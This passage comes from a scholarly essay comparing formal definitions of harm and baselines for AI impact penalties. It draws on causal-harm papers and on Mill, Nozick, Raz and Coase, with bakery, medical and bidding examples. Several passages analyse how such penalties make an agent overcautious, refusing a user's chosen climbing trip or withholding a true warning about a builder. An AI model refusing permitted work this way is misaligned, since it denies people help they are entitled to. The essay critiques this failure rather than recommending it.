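Richens and his co-authors define benefit as the mirror image of harm and prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have an expected gain of 0.3, so ordinary utility maximisation can't choose between them. A positive λ makes the agent require 1 + λ units of extra benefit for each extra unit of harm.

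The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is just as likely to kill people who would have recovered without it as people who wouldn't. If it killed only those whom the disease would have killed anyway, its harm would be 0, and if it killed only those who would have recovered, its harm would be 0.2. A trial would show 80% recovery in every case, so the agent can't calculate the harm from recovery rates alone. It needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and a noise term for everything unobserved. The agent can then keep the patient's noise terms the same, change the treatment and work out the new outcome.

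### What the counterfactual adds

Richens and colleagues argue that a cleverer ordinary reward would not do the same job. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and what actually happened, some change in how outcomes respond to actions will make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes in a fairly weak sense. The harm-penalised utility never makes a strictly harmful action optimal when λ is positive, but this is nearly true by definition, since an alternative with no less utility and less harm must score higher. The proof therefore gives a good reason to use counterfactuals if the aim is to avoid counterfactual harm, but it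 can't show that this is the right aim.

Their example of an investment assistant shows the practical difference. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The usual way to make the assistant cautious is to penalise variance. But an assistant with that penalty never makes the $10 trade, whatever the penalty's weight, and will cut or cancel her investment instead, because the penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant, with "leave the investment alone" as its default, either scales the investment up or takes the $10, depending on λ, and never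 lowers her expected return.

They also tried the method on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose will reduce the severity of symptoms, and harm meant having worse symptoms than without the drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with a λ of 100. Near the best dose, small improvements in the average effect came with steep increases in harm, so accepting 2% less effect cut the expected harm by 90%. This looks like a very good trade, but it was calculated on a fitted model, and no patient took a lower dose to test it. Utility also counted only symptom reduction, which leaves out the drug's side effects.

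In all these examples, the agent serves the same person it might harm. In the bakery case, h would use the rival's utility while the task reward remained the bakery's profit. The definition allows this because the agent may pursue any objective. If the default is to buy flour at the market price, h is the rival's monetary loss, so it is the same for competition and sabotage that cause equal losses.

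The account measures harm by whether someone is worse off "on balance", so it also offsets each person's losses with their gains. It therefore implies that the taxi passenger whose broken leg kept him off a doomed flight suffered no harm, which was Perry's objection to adding interests together. This matters less for a penalty than for a court, because an agent in training learns from the average, and hardly any flights crash, so the expected harm from careless driving is still positive.

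### Risk, and many people at once

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 is the less harmful one but put the figures at 16% and 20%. In place of a default action they use a *default utility* d, a level above which an outcome doesn't count as harm. If an action causes an outcome with utility u where another action would have led to u′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

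and the agent's action counts at the largest such value. Suppose a restaurant bill comes to $100 and a 20% tip is customary, so d is 0.2 on a scale where a $100 tip is worth 1. If Alice has only $5 on her and leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04. With $30 in her wallet, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although the waiter would of course prefer $30.

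They take a cure as the default for the treatments and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients dead, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 has a harm score of 16%. Treatment 2 scores the full 20%, including patients the disease would have killed, because the treatment actually killed them. They object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so an agent minimising harm would rather do nothing than give treatment 2, although doing nothing leaves 50% of patients dead instead of 20%. This is less of a problem for the harm-penalised utility than for pure harm minimisation, because the utility still counts recoveries. Treatment 2 has a utility of 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so it stays ahead until λ reaches 3, but the drug-dose calculation used a λ of 100.

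When outcomes are uncertain, expected harm can also rank options differently from how people do. Beckers and colleagues imagine driverless cars that have a fatal crash once in a million trips at the speed limit and once in two million at 80% of it. A quick trip is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. On their definition, driving at the speed limit has an expected harm of about 0.5 per trip, from the crashes that slower driving would have prevented, while driving slowly has an expected harm of about 0.1, from the delay. People still want the faster car. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues pass each probability through a *weighting function* before multiplying it by the harm. If the function turns one in two million into 0, the faster car has the lower weighted harm.

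Building this into a penalty would be dangerous, even though it may describe how people think about everyday risks, because over ten million trips the ignored risk amounts to about five deaths. People also make the opposite mistake and overreact to frightening risks. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policymaker has to weigh how people treat small risks against how they ought to treat them.

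The simplest way to extend a measure of harm from one person to a population is to add up everyone's harm. In one well-known example, five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy man called Billy is walking past the hospital. Maximising total utility favours taking his organs. Minimising total harm doesn't, if the default is that everybody continues in their current state of health, because taking Billy's organs then harms him and leaving him alone harms no one.

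But a single total leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Both totals are 1,000, but we would object much more if the victims all came from one poor minority than if they were random. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person also has the same expected total as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. And if a headache counts for anything, enough headaches outweigh a premature death. In the bakery's case, an order of flour that makes 10,000 households each pay a penny more adds the same 100 to the total as ruining the rival's week.

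Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed surcharge, α, if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a threshold, β. In the two-policy example, the average over the whole population is 0.01. If the 1,000 victims are a listed group, their average is 1, so with a β of 0.5 the total rises from 1,000 to 1,000 + α. The surcharge reflects a real moral concern, but someone has to list the groups in advance. It also doesn't affect the choice between policies when every available policy harms some listed group enough to trigger it.

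### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to ranking actions by how many people each one leaves worse off. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
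| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Suppose a patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of their outcome under another. Strong antibiotics then do better than no treatment for 58% of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for 58%. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But leaving patients untreated does better than weak antibiotics for 69% of them, so two switches that each helped more patients than they harmed have left most patients worse off than with no treatment. Other assumptions about how the outcomes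 are related change the percentages, but the first two are always at least 50% and the third is always at least two-thirds.

The circle arises because the rule counts how often people are worse off but ignores by how much, so saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing a cured patient some nausea. The circle also depends on changing the comparison at each step. The harm-penalised utility includes the size of each loss, and with one fixed default it gives every action a single number, so its rankings can't form a circle. They could if the default moved each time the doctor adopted a new treatment.

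Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call *interventionist harm*, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility across the population is lower than that of the standard treatment. This definition always ranks treatments consistently, and a trial can estimate the harm without guessing what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5. Another scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order puts strong antibiotics first, weak ones second and no treatment last, and a third scale reverses that ranking.

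A more serious problem for a penalty is that interventionist harm lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, which counterfactual harm was meant to prevent. The two treatments with 80% recovery are again exactly equal, because the deaths of patients who would have lived without treatment 2 are offset by other patients' recoveries.

### Harm over a sequence of decisions

A reinforcement-learning agent makes many decisions in a row, whereas the formulas so far cover only one. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge for harm at every step:

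R_t(a) = Y_t(a) − β · HR(X_t; a, a′)

Y_t is the outcome at step t, X_t describes the patient's current state and β is the penalty weight. HR is the *harm rate*, the probability that a patient in this state does worse with action a than with a reference action a′. A variant uses the average size of the loss instead. In the paper's opening example, operating on four patients at each of two steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but the average harm rate is 1/2. If the doctor operates at the first step and gives medication at the second, the total drops only to 29 and the average harm rate falls to 1/4.

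The method estimates the harm rate for each record in a dataset, subtracts the penalty from that record's reward, and then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted rewards. The estimate needs the correlation ρ between how a patient does with one action and how the same patient would have done with the other. No patient gets both, so the researcher can't observe ρ and has to assume a value. Suppose patients average 10 with surgery and 9 with medication, both with a standard deviation of 2. Under the normal model that Li and his co-authors use, the harm rate of surgery is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.9. If ρ is exactly 1, surgery harms nobody. All four values of ρ are compatible with the same data, so Li and his co-authors recommend trying a range.

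They tested the method on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With ρ set to 0, the results were:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Learned, no penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| Learned, β = 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |

The largest penalty removes about three-quarters of the harm. Li and colleagues describe the outcome as comparable, but it is 16% lower, which seems a substantial loss. Their formula makes harm depend on ρ, yet the unpenalised policy's reported harm rate is the same at all three values they tried. Presumably they varied ρ in training and held it fixed in evaluation. If so, we learn little from the test about how much the measured harm depends on the assumption.

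A penalty on harm to outsiders would also undercount lasting losses, because the harm term compares only immediate outcomes from the current state. When Y is a patient's own outcome, a delayed loss to the patient still lowers later values of Y. But if Y were the bakery's profit and the rival were harmed, the lockout would count only in the hour when it began. In every later hour the account would be disabled whatever the agent did, so the harm rate would be 0, much as with the stepwise baseline in AUP.

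### Considerate agents

An older proposal gets round this by using the other person's whole future. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent its ordinary reward while it works and then, when it finishes in some final state s′, add a term for how well others can do from there:

γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

V is a possible value function for someone else, P(V) is the probability that it is the right one, and γ is the discount factor. The *caring coefficient* α₂ sets how much others count, and α₁ multiplies the agent's own reward. The value functions in AUP describe what the agent itself could achieve, but these may belong to someone with different abilities, so the rival's loss isn't hidden when the agent has the password.

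The basic term rewards the agent for helping others as well as discouraging harm. To penalise losses alone, the designer can replace V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start and gains nothing by leaving them better off. Another version guards against rare disasters by using only the value function that gives the lowest value.

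The experiments took place in a gridworld where agents collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box, and leave. Every step costs 1. In one test, two agents worked at the same time and the first received a share, α₂, of the second's reward:

| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

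If the first agent is selfish, it leaves with the key, and the second agent can never make its box. Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it becomes worthwhile for the first agent once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. In this example, much higher values of α₂ achieve no more overall. Above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second go first, giving up 8 so that the second can gain 8. In a version where the agents worked one after the other, high coefficients led the first to carry extra wood to the factory, which left it 12 worse off.

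In two smaller examples, the result depends heavily on how the designer combines people's values. In the first, several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If the designer uses the average, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If the designer uses the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If the designer penalises only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for one agent. When every change makes someone worse off, a penalty on losses alone can favour changing nothing, even if most people would gain.

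The second example concerns a garden on the shortest path to an exit. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, retell it with names. Alice owns the garden and loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers, and Bob also wants to reach the exit. An agent that gives Alice a weight of 0 walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes round. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. The agent is then preventing Bob's side effects as well as limiting its own, at Bob's expense.

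These are toy worlds, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They offer no method for learning a realistic distribution of other people's value functions. Different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so adding them up can favour people whose rewards are on a larger scale. An agent may also delay finishing its task to postpone the penalty for its effects on others, although they prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the task can be finished.

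The later paper makes the bolder claim that a well-aligned agent need not conform to social norms as such, because norms are perhaps best seen as useful tools or by-products of caring about others' welfare. A robot cook in a shared student kitchen would clean the pan and leave some milk because the next person needs them. That seems right for norms that protect somebody's prospects. But caring about others' welfare in this way wouldn't give the bakery's agent any reason to leave the rival's order book unread, since reading it doesn't change the rival's value function.

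### Theft and accident

Some philosophers think a theory of harm shouldn't depend on whether anyone did wrong. In *Harm* (2015), Rabenberg accepts Ben Bradley's requirement that such a theory must not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. Rabenberg thinks a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars is harmed a little. If a thief had taken the money, the thief would have wronged her, but Rabenberg holds that this wouldn't affect whether she was harmed. Beckers and colleagues also separate harm from blame, because natural events can cause harm too.

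The penalties in this section all assign losses to people, even if the agent knows those people only as a distribution of possible value functions. The counterfactual versions also separate losses the agent caused from losses that would have happened anyway. This covers two of Feinberg's five conditions, that A acts and that the action sets back B's interest. The formulas leave out the other three, which are fault, the lack of a justification or excuse, and the violation of a right. In the factory world, the second agent loses 90 when the first takes the key, whether the key was common property or belonged to the first agent. If Alice lost 20 whenever somebody used the public pavement outside her garden, that would have the same effect on the agent's route. A designer who wants the agent to treat competition and sabotage differently therefore has to build the rival's rights into the utilities,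 the weights or the default action.

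## Does the choice of baseline already decide what counts as wrong?

A designer can build someone's rights into a measure of harm by choosing the default action, without changing anybody's utilities. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In one, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give a treatment with a 60% cure rate, but the doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. In the other, a passer-by with no duty of care decides not to treat someone with the same disease, who also dies.

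For the doctor, the default action is treatment 1. The patient died untreated, and there is a 60% chance that treatment 1 would have saved them, so the counterfactual harm is 0.6. For the passer-by, the default is not to treat, which is what he did, so the harm is 0. His failure to benefit the patient may be reprehensible, but it isn't harm on this measure. Both patients died untreated, so the 0.6 comes from the doctor's duty, even though the formula has no term for duties.

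Some comparison is unavoidable. A loss of 100 is 100 less than something, whether that is what the person had before, would have had otherwise or should have had. Some philosophers have tried to avoid a comparison by defining harm as causing a bad state, such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object that a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief is still rich, which is hardly a bad state, yet the theft seems harmful. They add that anyone who calls a state bad has to set a level of utility below which states are bad, and that level is also a baseline.

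### Who chooses the default action?

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of what they call a *harm query*, which also needs a causal model and a utility function before it can be answered. A drug trial similarly needs a control group to show how well the drug works. They offer no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever is asking, which they see as an advantage because no single default gives sensible answers everywhere.

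A standard puzzle shows what guides the choice of baseline. Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. Intuitively she hasn't harmed him, so the baseline must be that she keeps them. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the baseline is that she hands the clubs over, and she harms him by keeping them. Richens et al. explicitly attribute the difference to whether Alice has an ethical obligation to hand them over.

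Elsewhere, Richens and colleagues insist that the default is a point of comparison, not a moral norm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that, on this approach, nobody can do harm by performing the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. With the guidelines as the default, the harm is 0, although the treatment killed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that this result is trivial, since no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone who wants to know what the drug did should use "no treatment" as the default. The harm is then 0.5, because half of such patients would have recovered untreated.

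This reply works for an analyst who can try one default after another, but the designer of an impact penalty has to put a default into the formula before training starts. If that default is following the guidelines, no treatment in the guidelines incurs a penalty, however many patients react badly to it. If it is "no treatment", a doctor who abandons a patient incurs no penalty. So the definition may contain no norm, but a designer will usually need one to choose the default.

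Even with the default fixed, choosing which consequences to count can involve a moral judgement. In one case Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before a better thief would have taken his $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal model, and in both the default is that Alice does nothing. If we count all the consequences, both the theft and the shot leave Bob better off. Intuitively, though, only the theft harmed him. To get that answer, Richens and colleagues ignore the theft's effect on the second thief, which gives a harm of 1, but include the shot's effect on Eve. Their reason is that Alice fired to spare Bob the torture, but the causal model doesn't include motives.

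### A default utility and a contrast

The definition that Beckers and colleagues give in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* settles whether there was harm, not how much. It relies on a default utility, d, as their measure in *Quantifying Harm* does. Suppose an agent did x and the outcome for some person was o. Then x harmed that person if:

- **H1.** The utility of o is below d.
- **H2.** For some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

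The harm is *strict* if, in addition:

- **H3.** Doing x′ would not in fact have led to anything worse than o.

H2 relies on *contrastive causation*, which compares one action with another and one outcome with another. Roughly, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if x′ would have led to o′ with certain other facts held as they actually were. Holding facts fixed handles cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a heart attack kills a man a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, but the cannonball did not actually kill him. If we hold that fact fixed, he would have survived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him, provided that d is the utility of being alive.

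The contrast is also needed when d cannot be reached. If the best possible operation gives a patient only temporary relief, the patient is still below the default of good health, but the surgeon has done no harm because no alternative would have led to a better outcome.

In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds, and whether Batman harmed him depends on d. If d is Robin's utility without clubs, Robin is not below it, and Batman has not harmed him. In a second version, Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that d is now Robin's utility *with* clubs, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them. The two versions have the same actions, causal structure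 and utilities.

They give no method for choosing the default d, because reasonable people can disagree about it. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by performing euthanasia may simply be using different defaults.

Richens and colleagues point out a problem with measuring harm against a default utility d. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals some amount K, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him K. Bob still has $1, so if d is $1, the theft counts as harmless. To count the whole theft as harm, d would have to be at least 1 + K, so the default would rise with the amount stolen. A penalty based on a fixed d would let an agent steal freely from anyone whose friends make up the loss.

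### The expected course and the required course

Robin's claim to the clubs rests on habit, whereas the customer in the golf shop has paid. Beckers and colleagues conflate expectation with entitlement when they remark that nothing in the original story suggests Robin is "entitled to expect golf clubs". What people expect is often what they are entitled to, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick, writing about coercion in 1969, described a case in which the two differ.

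Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether a proposal would leave the recipient worse or better off than some baseline. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every day says he will not beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task now. This is an offer compared with the expected course of events, in which the slave is beaten anyway, but a threat compared with the morally required course, in which nobody beats or owns him. Nozick used whichever course the recipient prefers as the baseline, so the slave faces a threat.

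The choice of baseline matters less for an ordinary robbery. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists what a passer-by might expect, want or have a right to as possible baselines, and she normally expects to keep her money, wants to keep it and has a right to it. Ordinary trade is harder to handle with a baseline of what people expect. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

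"Default action" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean what an agent is obliged to do or what it normally does. Suppose the designer estimates the default from the bakery agent's own records, and the agent has locked the rival out of its ordering account every Monday for a year. Another lockout the next Monday would match the default, so its measured harm would be 0. If the agent left the account alone, the measured benefit would be 100.

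### Four baselines compared

The next table applies four baselines to the two people who gave no treatment and to the bakery's options of competing with its rival or sabotaging it, either of which costs the rival 100. It assumes a competent purchasing manager would compete on price but wouldn't disable anyone's account.

| Baseline | Doctor | Passer-by | Competition | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
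| Doing nothing | no loss | no loss | 100 | 100 |
| The person's earlier condition | death | death | 100 | 100 |
| A competent human in the same role | death, if treatable | no loss | 0 | 100 |
| What the person is entitled to | death, if treatable | no loss | 0 | 100 |

"Doing nothing" and "earlier condition" include no standard of conduct, so neither baseline distinguishes the doctor from the passer-by or competition from sabotage. A designer may still choose one of these factual baselines for a moral reason, such as choosing inaction because people generally have no duty to help strangers. An earlier-condition baseline also protects whatever people held, rightly or not. If the rival has stolen ten sacks of the bakery's flour and the agent takes them back, the rival counts as ten sacks worse off.

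The table counts the deaths against both people because both patients used to be alive. Perry, who defends the earlier-condition baseline, would count them against neither. He also requires that the person's conduct caused the worsening, and he doubts that a pure omission can cause anything. He applies this to Feinberg's example of a doctor who improves a patient's health but negligently does less than she should have done. To say that she harmed the patient, as he wanted to, Feinberg had to compare the patient's condition with what it would have been if she had acted *as she should*, not just differently. His test had looked factual, but it now depended on a standard of conduct. Perry says that the doctor failed to confer a benefit, and that her duty to confer it makes no difference.

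The human baseline depends on a judgment about who counts as "competent". A survey could establish how purchasing managers behave, but it would include careless and dishonest ones, and somebody would have to decide whom to leave out. This baseline gives a different result from the entitlement baseline where common practice is bad. If every manager in town pays the mill two months late, an agent that does the same causes no loss by the human baseline, even though the mill's contract entitles it to prompt payment.

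The entitlement baseline has an explicit standard. A designer might take some entitlements from existing boundaries, such as who owns which account. The baseline counts only losses of things people had a right to, so it comes close to measuring wrongful setbacks alone. But it doesn't account for fault or excuse, so a doctor who gives no treatment because she has fainted causes the same measured loss as one who gives none out of indifference.

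### What a human would have done

Human conduct is a natural baseline for software that takes over a human's job, but comparing the two case by case can count against a system that is better overall. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do. It overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. But the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so only the outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

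In an invented example, humans would miss 100 tumours in 1,000 patients, and the system misses 60, including 30 that humans would have caught. Every tumour found saves a life, so the system saves 40 more patients in total. If human diagnosis is the default, the system also harms 30 patients, and its harm-penalised utility falls below the humans' once the harm weight λ exceeds 40/30, or about 1.33. If the system itself is the default, its harm is 0 whatever the value of λ.

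Their case of a driverless car shows that the list of alternatives matters as well. The car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert him and drives into a safety fence, injuring him. Bob's utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the vehicle and 1 for no injury, and d is 1.

Suppose the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 holds because the car never hit the stationary vehicle, and if we hold that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and claim it was justified.

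Bob says he would have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him belongs on the list, H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, which is partly about Bob's driving and partly about whether the manufacturer owed him the chance to try.

### Who harms whom?

Counting losses without making any of these judgements can't identify who is harming whom, as the economist Coase (1960) explained in *The Problem of Social Cost*. When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, people usually ask how to restrain the factory, but restraining it would harm its owner. Coase called the problem reciprocal, and held that the real question is which side should be allowed to harm the other. In another of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Restricting the machinery would allow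 more doctoring but mean fewer sweets, and Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

The bakery's night-time mixer raises the same problem. Suppose that baking at night earns 120, the neighbours' lost sleep is worth 150, λ is 1 and the baseline is inaction. If the agent has to switch the mixer on, inaction means a quiet night. Running the mixer scores 120 − 150, or −30, so the agent leaves it off. If the mixer runs on a timer, inaction means a noisy night. The neighbours lose nothing compared with that baseline, so letting the mixer run scores 120, and the agent does so. In practice, the neighbours' right to a quiet night depends on whether the mixer runs on a timer. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same defect.

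The mixer does send noise into the bedrooms, while the sleepers send nothing into the bakery, but that is a fact about causes and does not follow from the sizes of the losses. Comparing losses, as Coase does, avoids the question. It would mean stopping the mixer with or without a timer, because 150 is more than 120. However, an agent that only compared losses would also sabotage the rival, since the bakery would gain 120 and the rival would lose 100.

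### Can a baseline stay factual?

Joseph Raz went further, arguing that harm itself depends on what people are owed. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle?* quotes his view that people can harm someone by leaving him worse off "than he should then be". On this view, failing in a duty to improve someone's situation harms him even if he is no worse off than before. Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the meaning of "causing harm" implies that the act is at least provisionally wrong, and that the harm principle has no concrete content until a moral theory supplies it.

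Tahzib favours a view of this kind, but it awkwardly implies that if judgements of harm depend on prior judgements about rights, harm can't do much to explain which rights people have. Raz used the idea to argue that a government harms its citizens if it fails in a duty to provide them with valuable options. Tahzib shows that the same form of argument could support compulsory seat belts, and that even an inquisitor could try it by appealing to people's interest in salvation. He would exclude the inquisitor by requiring the underlying moral theory to be at least minimally plausible. An entitlement baseline is just as flexible. If a designer believes that bakers have a right to their regular customers, competition registers as a loss of 100, and nothing in the measurement would show that the belief might be mistaken.

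But people can measure a loss without a theory of rights, so Raz's claim is too strong if it denies this. The figure of 0.5 for the allergic patient depends on a causal model and a comparison with no treatment. Two people who disagree about what doctors owe their patients can still agree on that figure. Perry also keeps his comparison factual, although he accepts that we need moral argument to say what someone's interests are and what counts as an adverse effect on them.

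A factual baseline leads to some implausible verdicts. Tahzib describes someone who buys a coffee for another person, gives in to temptation and drinks it himself. If the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, he has harmed the other person. By the same test, someone who breaks another person's leg does no harm if a second attacker would otherwise have broken both. If the baseline is the person's earlier condition, someone who prevents a patient from recovering seems to do no harm, since the patient is no worse off than before. Perry suggests that preventing recovery sets back a natural potential to heal, but he admits that this idea could easily turn back into the counterfactual test he rejects. A fixed default of inaction handles the coffee correctly, because the other person would have got none if the buyer had done nothing, but it does not penalize a doctor who abandons a patient.

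The philosopher Anna Folland, whose defence of the harm principle Tahzib discusses, thinks we can accept such flaws because other respected principles, such as the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it, also rely on the word "harm" without a problem-free theory of it. Tahzib replies that harm is the central idea in the harm principle, whereas the other principle centres on the difference between doing and allowing. His reply applies even more strongly to an impact penalty, which has to produce a number in every case. Still, some flaws matter more than others in training. A purchasing agent will rarely break something that somebody else was about to break, but it will have chances every day to leave a bill unpaid or a warning unsent, and an inaction baseline would let it do so without penalty.

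## What does a penalty on every setback get wrong?

An inaction baseline also counts many losses that people cause without wronging anyone, such as the one the bakery causes its rival by competing. A designer might leave these losses out of the penalty because of what an agent would do to avoid them.

### Three losses that people may cause

Suppose an agent prepares bids for a roofing firm, and a contract is worth 50 to the firm and 50 to the runner-up. If the firm wins, the runner-up is 50 worse off than if the firm had not bid. The other bidders are no worse off, because they would not have won anyway. With a penalty weight of λ, the reward for winning is 50 − 50λ, so once λ exceeds 1 the agent does better to stay out or bid too high to win. If the runner-up is struggling and the contract is worth 100 to it, the same is true at any λ above 0.5. The calculation does not include the customer's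 saving from a cheaper roof.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others". He accepted that the loss is real, and he called trade a social act that society may in principle regulate. But he thought people in general are better off if everyone pursues their aims undeterred by such losses, so disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared them. He thought society should step in only when someone succeeds by fraud, treachery or force. A penalty on every setback can't make that distinction, because the runner-up loses the same 50 whether the winning firm competed fairly or bribed the customer's surveyor.

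True information can do as much damage as competition. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether a builder is reliable, and public court records show that two of the builder's roofs have collapsed. An honest answer is worth 40 to the homeowner and loses the builder a job worth 60. If the default is to say nothing, the assistant keeps quiet at any λ above 2/3. The homeowner may then end up with a bad roof, but the measured harm of silence is 0. A false report that cost the builder 60 would incur the same penalty as the true one. An assistant that repeated a patient's medical history could wrong the patient without saying anything false, but that depends on a duty of confidence, which can't be inferred from the size of the loss.

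People also accept risks. Suppose a day's climbing is worth 30 to someone if all goes well, but carries a 1% chance of an injury that leaves her 2,000 worse off than staying at home would have. On average she gains 9.7, so she asks her assistant to book the trip. The expected counterfactual harm is 1% of 2,000, or 20, which makes the harm-penalised utility 9.7 − 20λ. The assistant therefore refuses if λ is 0.5 or more.

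Mill discussed a similar case, in which someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger of an accident, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. Only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. By this standard, the assistant should tell the climber about the 1% and then book the trip. If she goes anyway, the warning doesn't reduce a setback penalty, because her expected harm is still 20.

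All this assumes that the penalty counts interests in Feinberg's sense. A designer who used people's preferences instead would count far more setbacks. In The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, the philosopher C. L. Ten discusses R. M. Hare's view that harming people means frustrating their desires. Ten points out that a Jew quietly going about his business would then be harming any fanatical Nazis who wanted him dead, and the more fanatical they were, the more he would harm them. Hare thought that such desires would never outweigh the victims' in real life. Ten is less confident that this holds for milder prejudices, which a large majority may share. An agent with this kind of penalty would lose reward for helping a member of an unpopular religion rent a flat, because the neighbours would be displeased. On Ten's reading, Mill thought that mere disapproval was not a harm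 and so should not be weighed at all.

### Loss without legal injury

Lawyers use the term *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury, for a loss that gives the person who suffers it no legal claim. *Injuria* here means the violation of a legal right, and a person can suffer a large loss without one.

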